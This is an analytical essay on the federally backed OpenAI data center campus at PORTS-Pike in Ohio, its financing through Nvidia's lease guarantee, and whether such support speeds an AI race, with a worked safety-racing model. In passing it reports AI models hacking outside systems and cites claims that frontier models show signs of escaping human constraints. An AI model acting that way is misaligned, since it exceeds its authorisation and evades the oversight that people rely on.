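The ownership of the Ohio plant is still unclear. The March announcements describe SB Energy as the builder, and Commerce named it as the operator. But under the trade terms, the US government sets up and controls a special company for each project. The two governments split the cash equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest, then the United States takes 90 percent. *Details emerge about US-Japan deal's massive gas, nuclear AI projects* (Marshall and Camacho, 2026) reports that Japan and the United States will jointly own the gas plants NextEra is building under the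 same deal. Bloomberg's *US to Own Nuclear Reactors Paid for by Japan Investment Fund* (2025) reported a plan for outright federal ownership of reactors. A US-controlled company will probably own at least part of the Ohio plant too.

On March 20, 2026, the Energy and Commerce departments announced a partnership with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) said the department was leasing land at the old plant to an SB Energy affiliate. In return, SB Energy would pay for faster cleanup of the site and for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and substations. Pounds reported that the lease was still unsigned in late August.

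Federal land may matter less to this project than the announcement suggested. Two months after it, SB Energy applied for a state permit to build on private land (Forster 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*). In its notice to the federal permitting council, the company also placed the 10 GW complex next to the old plant. The council admitted the project to FAST-41 in June. OpenAI now describes the campus as a mix of private and federal land.

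OpenAI (2026) announced its 20-year lease on August 17. The lease covers about 8 GW of IT power, and the 10 GW in most headlines is the planned generating capacity. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers, and OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available. The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028, mostly over AEP's existing lines. The rest, due by 2032, needs new gas plants and a high-voltage line about 50 miles long.

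The permits for SB Energy's Ohio project are running late. Key federal reviews were scheduled to finish in late December 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. In July the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency found the company's water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands, endangered species and alternatives. In September the permitting council reported that the Army Corps permit would be delayed because SB Energy had redrawn the project to avoid a cultural site. The application now covers less than 500 acres, down from more than 1,000 (Forster 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*).

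Ohio EPA held a public meeting on November 4 about the effects on 14 streams and 18 wetlands (previewed in Salley, 2026, *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits*). The agency has also warned that pumping groundwater could draw the old plant's solvent pollution off the site (Salley, 2026, *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’*). As of mid-November, SB Energy was starting to grade a small area where it already had permits and expected to begin building the first phase by the end of the year. FAST-41 did not prevent these delays, which came from SB Energy's redesign and a state's questions.

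The gas plant would also start small. Ohio regulators are considering a first unit of 1.7 GW, less than a fifth of the planned total (Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026)). The developer hopes to have the first part running in late 2028.

### How Nvidia's guarantee works

SB Energy has to borrow for the buildings years before OpenAI pays any rent, and OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia is therefore using its own credit to support the financing. For leases covering the first 4.25 GW, it has given a residual-value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset is later worth less than an agreed minimum. In exchange, the site will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

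State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) quotes the main terms of the guarantee from Nvidia's securities filing. The guarantee can take effect if OpenAI misses lease payments, or if it becomes insolvent and defaults. SB Energy's site then needs a new tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia can help find one or take over the lease itself. If the replacement lease or sale brings in less than the guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference and OpenAI must reimburse it in full.

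Suppose, using invented numbers, that one building's lease has a guaranteed minimum value of $10 billion when OpenAI stops paying, and a new tenant signs a lease worth $6 billion. Nvidia pays SB Energy the $4 billion difference, and OpenAI owes Nvidia the same amount. If OpenAI is bankrupt and its creditors get 10 cents on the dollar, Nvidia recovers $400 million and loses $3.6 billion. If the new lease had been worth $10 billion, Nvidia would have paid nothing.

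Nvidia's total payments can't exceed $105 billion. If shortfalls across the campus totaled $120 billion, again an invented figure, SB Energy and its lenders would bear the last $15 billion. According to Nvidia's quarterly report, the guarantee takes effect in nine phases as buildings open, starting in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, and the company's exposure falls as OpenAI pays rent. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia also has an option to support about 3.8 GW more.

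The cap works out to about $25 billion per GW, roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate for a data center without chips. But the guaranteed value also includes power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. The guarantee doesn't cover the chips, which Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates could cost $150 billion to $200 billion per generation.

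Nvidia's protection for SB Energy has a gap if OpenAI leaves without defaulting. Deutscher, relaying press reports, wrote that Nvidia would cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI scrapped the lease and no other tenant appeared. The filing describes a narrower obligation, which ends if OpenAI terminates a lease under that lease's terms. SB Energy's losses would then depend on how much OpenAI has to pay to leave.

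### Who loses if demand falls short

OpenAI's finances make this more than a remote possibility. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months. The Next Web reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so OpenAI was spending about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. But revenue had almost tripled in a year, and OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly.

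SoftBank, OpenAI and Nvidia, which own SB Energy, would take losses early at PORTS-Pike. SB Energy has a $430 billion project backlog but earned almost nothing from data centers in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. Its lenders have Nvidia's backing for about half of the campus, but the deal gives no such protection to whoever buys the chips.

Nvidia can afford the $105 billion guarantee today. Its business segments earned $66.6 billion in operating income in the quarter to July 2026, so paying the full amount would take less than five months' earnings. But OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and Nvidia would then be selling fewer chips and new tenants would be hardest to find. Nvidia says this isn't circular financing because OpenAI will pay the rent. That is an answer only for normal times, and State of AI is right that the lease depends on Nvidia's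 credit. Nvidia has limited the risk somewhat by guaranteeing less than the roughly $250 billion it had considered, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*.

The US Treasury has guaranteed none of this. Japan's public lenders carry much of the risk on the gas plant, though the plant could sell its power to other customers if OpenAI left. Ohio households have some protection because SB Energy has promised to pay for the new transmission lines, and state rules require large new data centers to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the electricity they reserve. Power lines last much longer than that, so households' protection also depends on the terms after year 12.

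### The dispute over a federal backstop

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing. A federal guarantee would lower OpenAI's interest costs because lenders would expect taxpayers to repay them if OpenAI could not. After an outcry, she said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had made her point unclear.

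David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, replied the next day: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers, so others would take the place of any that failed. Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories.

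Sacks's argument against a bailout works for AI models, since customers can switch to a competitor, but it works less well for debt. If OpenAI failed, Oracle, SoftBank, Nvidia and their lenders could all lose money at once, and a future administration might feel pressure to rescue them. Ruling out a bailout in advance is useful, but it isn't binding.

OpenAI had already asked for public money in another form. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, it proposed extending the CHIPS tax credit to AI data centers, server makers and parts of the electricity grid, which would require an act of Congress. If all of Abilene's estimated $31.2 billion cost qualified, a 35 percent credit would be worth $10.9 billion, nearly as much as the government has put into Intel. Unlike a guarantee, the credit would cost taxpayers money even if the data centers succeeded.

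### Is there an economic case for support?

Security is the best reason for government involvement. If a foreign state stole a frontier model, the developer would lose some business, but the United States could lose a military or intelligence advantage. The developer has little reason to pay for protection against that wider loss. It also has little reason to consider national security when choosing a location, and may be happy to build in the Gulf if power is cheaper there. This argument supports paying for secure data centers on American soil, but not for data centers in general.

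Slow permits are another reason to act, and speeding them up costs the Treasury little. But some of the burden may fall on other people. The first Ohio gas plant could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch, and its neighbors would have to live with the smog-forming pollution. A faster review helps everyone if it removes pointless waiting, but if it misses a problem like the groundwater pollution, the neighbors are in effect subsidizing the developer.

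Government can also help with coordination. A power company doesn't want to build without a customer, a data center can't open without power, and lenders want to see both. AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, said the Ohio investment would not have been possible without the partnership (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026)), though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Crusoe brought a site, a customer and a gas plant together at Abilene without a federal partnership, but a 50-mile transmission line is harder to arrange privately.

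The main objection to federal support is that companies would build most of these data centers anyway. Work at Abilene began before the White House announcement, and Nvidia says most of its customers arrange their own land, power and buildings. Federal help therefore probably affects who builds, where and how soon more than how much gets built.

That makes favoritism a serious concern. The president chooses which projects Japan's money funds, and one of the first went to a SoftBank subsidiary. Competitors that need power in the same region must go through PJM's ordinary process for connecting new plants, which can take one to two years of study. PJM has said the Portsmouth plant would have to do the same, which would limit the advantage.

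The complaint that the public takes risks without sharing the returns applies only partly to PORTS-Pike. The federal government has put little cash into the project and could get most of the gas plant's later income. It would collect taxes and rent but get no share of OpenAI's profits from the data centers. The complaint would apply much more to a federal guarantee of OpenAI's debt, because taxpayers would cover the losses while shareholders kept the gains.

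Another approach is to ask for security in return for support. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed "special compute zones", where the government would speed up permits and power for very large AI data centers and developers would accept stronger security. Companies have too little reason to provide this security themselves. It is also cheaper to plan for security early, because a developer can't easily redesign a finished building to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

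Faster permits give the government leverage only over developers that need them. In Milam County, the developers withdrew their federal wetlands request, so offering to speed it up would have gained the government nothing. The government has more to bargain with in Ohio, where SB Energy wants federal land and Japanese financing as well as permits. The published terms there cover cleanup, transmission costs and community funding, and the government could add security requirements to the land lease before the two sides sign it.

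## Does this support speed up an AI race?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states move faster or spend less on safety because they fear falling behind. US developers are racing each other, and the United States is racing China. The leads in both races are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

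Government support could speed up these races by adding compute, which lets developers train stronger models sooner. But the federal measures have had little time to take effect. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, a site that predates them. Amodei (2026) dates the recent jump in the speed of AI progress to roughly the summer of 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. None of the Energy Department's sites had opened by then. If faster permits speed up AI, most of the effect should come after 2028.

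Official talk of a race can have an effect much sooner, because a rival can react to a speech before construction starts. The White House titled its plan "Winning the Race", and it opens with President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025)). A Chinese official who reads that has reason to expect the United States won't hold back.

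Large fixed costs may also push companies to release products quickly. Once a data center opens, the rent is due whether or not the next model is ready, and OpenAI is already losing money. There is little evidence that this pressure has weakened safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That looks like haste, but nothing links it specifically to data center costs. On the day of the report, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thinks investor pressure is a real problem.

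### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

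Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. To overtake, the rival has to set its safety just below *s* − *D*, where *s* is the leader's safety. It then wins, and its expected value is about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival. Overtaking therefore pays only if

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

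So the leader can keep its safety at *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the rival a reason to cut corners and overtake it. This matches the result Armstrong and colleagues state for when capabilities are known.

If *e* = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, a safety level of 0.5 would let the rival win with a level just under 0.3. The rival would do so, because a 30 percent chance of success is better than the zero it gets from losing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the rival can't get ahead even by cutting its own to zero. The risk of disaster is then 0.8, compared with 0.4 for a lead of 0.6. These numbers aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how to convert a gigawatt or a month's lead into the model's units.

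In the model, then, support lowers risk when it widens a lead and raises risk when it narrows one. Enmity (*e*) matters as much as the lead. With a lead of 0.2, halving *e* to 0.5 cuts the risk from 0.8 to 0.6. Race rhetoric could therefore cancel out the benefit of a bigger lead. If a building program raised the US lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but the rhetoric around it raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, risk would rise from 0.6 to 0.7.

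The permit reforms are open to every US developer with a large enough project. If the reforms add equally to each company's capability, the leads between US companies stay the same, and so does the risk from the race between them. In that case, the US lead over China grows, so the risk from the international race falls. But companies with equal access may not benefit equally. Those short of electricity gain the most, and they could be leaders or followers.

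The Ohio campus's effect is easier to judge, because much of the federal help there goes to a single developer's supplier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic is currently winning the race between US companies. If he is right, helping OpenAI catch up would narrow Anthropic's lead and raise the risk. Easier permits could also bring in new competitors. With *e* = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk under the formula for known capabilities rises from two thirds with two teams to five sixths with five.

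The model has a serious gap for this purpose because it doesn't represent time. Each team's capability is fixed, and the race happens once. In the model, support that made every developer faster would leave the risk unchanged, even if it halved the time available for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. That loss of time is one of the main concerns in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), along with secrecy and damage to US-Chinese cooperation on safety.

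Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a lagging team's recklessness matters only because the leader responds to it. But a developer in second place could also lose control of its system. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A game is weak evidence about governments, but the result suggests that a longer US lead might make Chinese developers take more risks.

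Researchers also disagree about whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. In the same two-team case, the average risk is one half if nobody knows any team's capability and two thirds if everyone does. On that basis, publicizing every new gigawatt of data center capacity is slightly harmful. But the teams in this model can't make a deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Secrecy may be safer in a race that nobody can stop, but a company or state that agrees to slow down will want to check that its rival has done the same.

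### The case for building

The White House argues in the Plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarized the Plan as treating AI dominance as foundational to national security. The best reply is that this is mostly a reason to have a large, healthy industry over decades, and doesn't show that reaching any particular capability six months earlier is worth an added risk of disaster.

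OpenAI's version is about electricity. In its October 2025 letter to the White House, it said that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW, and it urged the government to close the gap. The comparison overstates the problem for AI. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which run at full power only part of the time. China is also not ahead in AI despite adding more capacity, and its AI developers are short of advanced chips more than of power.

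A more careful argument is that a US lead gives it time for safety. A country that is well ahead can stop to fix a problem without being overtaken, whereas evenly matched rivals can't. This is the logic of *D*/*e*, and it is the best reason for someone worried about AI to support Stargate. But it depends on the leader using its lead to slow down when necessary, and Trump has treated the lead as a reason not to. In September 2026 he told reporters that the country was not going to put "brakes" on AI because it was leading China by a lot and would keep it that way, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

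Competition between US companies makes it harder for any one of them to use the country's lead over China to slow down for safety. If Anthropic is nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer and two months ahead of OpenAI, it can pause for only about two months before it loses first place. The other seven months are useful for safety only if US companies slow down together, and building more data centers doesn't help them do that.

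Supporters also argue that compute in the United States is easier to secure and inspect than compute in the Gulf or elsewhere. A US location does help, but someone still needs the authority to inspect, and Biden's conditions for federal sites, which included cooperation with the AI Safety Institute, no longer apply.

The Plan does call for safety research. It recommends that DARPA, the defense research agency, lead a program on interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model), methods of controlling AI systems, and resistance to attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is supposed to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and the Plan also calls for testbeds and a hackathon to find weaknesses. Critics who describe the Plan as pure acceleration tend to leave out these sensible measures. But the Plan gives them no budget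 or deadline, and no data center project has to wait for their results.

### The case against racing

More than 90 labor, environmental, consumer and other groups released a "People's AI Action Plan" in July 2025, just before the White House published its own. They objected that technology and oil lobbyists were writing the rules in ways that hurt workers, families, air and water. Their complaint is mainly about who benefits from the race and who is harmed by it. An administration official could fairly answer that the short statement has no plan for what to do if China builds anyway. But the groups' point about harm doesn't depend on China, because a gas plant pollutes the air for people living nearby whichever country wins.

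*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, found little evidence that China's government was racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Chinese policy put more weight on spreading useful AI through the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that US talk of a decisive race could bring one about, and that companies were using such talk to argue against regulation. His opponents can reply that Chinese leaders might conceal such a program or change course, and that by the time the evidence was clear it would be too late to respond. That is a reason for better intelligence on Chinese projects, and perhaps for some precautions, but a US sprint to superintelligence is a poor precaution if it makes China more likely to race too.

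*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the view among supporters of racing that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The paper argues that racing adds to the racer's own risks, may bring smaller benefits than supporters think, and makes the opponent more likely to race. The last point fails if China will go as fast as it can whatever the United States does, so a large part of the dispute depends on whether it will.

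In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, warned against a state-led sprint modeled on the Manhattan Project. They expect that a state on the verge of AI dominance would frighten its rivals into sabotage, first with cyberattacks and eventually perhaps with strikes on data centers. They also want the United States to stay competitive, including by making more chips at home. Stargate differs from a Manhattan Project because private companies own it, its sites are scattered, and it serves ordinary customers. But a foreign government can't easily tell a commercial 10 GW campus from a strategic one, particularly when the president describes both as part of a race.

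### What China has done

China published its Action Plan on Global AI Governance on July 26, 2025, three days after Trump's plan. It called for international cooperation, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new world organization for AI. Three days is too short for it to have been a response, and China had been promoting a global governance initiative since 2023. Judging from the plan, it doesn't look like the White House had just provoked China into speeding up its AI development, but a diplomatic document takes little effort to write.

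Spending is better evidence. In February 2025, a month after the Stargate announcement, Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The timing is equally consistent with a response to Stargate and a response to the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that January, which had raised demand for AI across China. The Chinese government's program to build data centers in its western provinces dates from 2022. Stargate may have prompted some additional spending, but China would have built a lot of compute anyway.

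Beijing has since sounded more worried about AI. In *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, the party warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. At the September summit in Washington, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). This counts against the claim that China will race whatever happens, although the country in second place always has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down.

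The US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, affects the gap more directly than any permit reform. Chinese developers had been getting around chip controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. The rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented overseas chips entirely. In the race model, the rule widens the lead and probably raises enmity. It is too early to tell which effect is larger.

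In the United States, Stargate sped up the race only if companies would have built more slowly without it. Amazon built its Indiana site for Anthropic outside the program, and Elon Musk's xAI had a huge training cluster running in Memphis in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Stargate may have pushed competitors to announce bigger plans, but they were already expanding. These sites are therefore evidence that companies are racing, but very little evidence of how much federal support has added to the race.

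### The calls to slow down in 2026

For most of 2025, the people asking AI companies to slow down worked outside them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. They argued that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that no company or country can risk slowing down alone.

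Amodei made the same case in September, and Altman and Musk responded favorably. The White House responded with an accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu summarized the terms as pressing ahead while companies police themselves.

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. It would also let the government block dangerous training or releases, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei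 and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits, also on November 30.

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, since rich companies can more easily afford audits and resident evaluators. Karpf, who is no ally of Sacks, also objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone goes. But the waiting period would be hardest on whoever has the strongest new model, which is probably Anthropic. In September, Sacks argued that the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return, with product liability keeping their conduct in check (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability works well for ordinary defects but poorly for a catastrophe that could exceed any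 company's ability to pay, and a company that slows down alone would still fall behind.

Anthropic has slowed down a little by delaying the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage of training) for at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. In the forecasters' model, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got a similar answer for superintelligence using the same model, so their result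 isn't independent confirmation.

Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the US lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research and development and negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. If a year is enough, a country can hope to use its lead to work on safety, and building data centers to extend that lead makes some sense. But no plausible number of data centers would extend it to ten years, if safety takes that long. If talks failed, Lifland would favor going as slowly as possible without losing to China, so he still sees some value in the lead.

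### Can faster building and deliberate pacing go together?

Fast permitting can in principle coexist with rules that pace AI development, because permits affect how much compute exists in 2028 or 2032, while pacing rules affect what developers do with it. A waiting period restricts a company's use of a new model for its own research, and a cap on research compute, which Lifland favors, works in a similar way. Under either rule, the data centers could still serve paying customers, so OpenAI could still cover its rent. A government order blocking a commercial release would be much harder to reconcile with the building program, because OpenAI, Oracle and their lenders are counting on revenue from new models.

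If developers hold back for two years but keep building data centers and triple their compute, they can move much faster once the limit ends. A temporary pause combined with rapid construction might therefore improve safety less than its length suggests, unless the limit tightens as compute grows or stays in place until safety research has caught up.

The hardest part may be how China sees a United States that builds data centers quickly while its AI companies privately pace themselves. Chinese analysts can see a new campus in satellite images but not a company waiting 60 days to use its own model, so to them this looks the same as racing. Inspectors could help them tell the difference, and a few very large sites are easier to inspect than hundreds of small ones.
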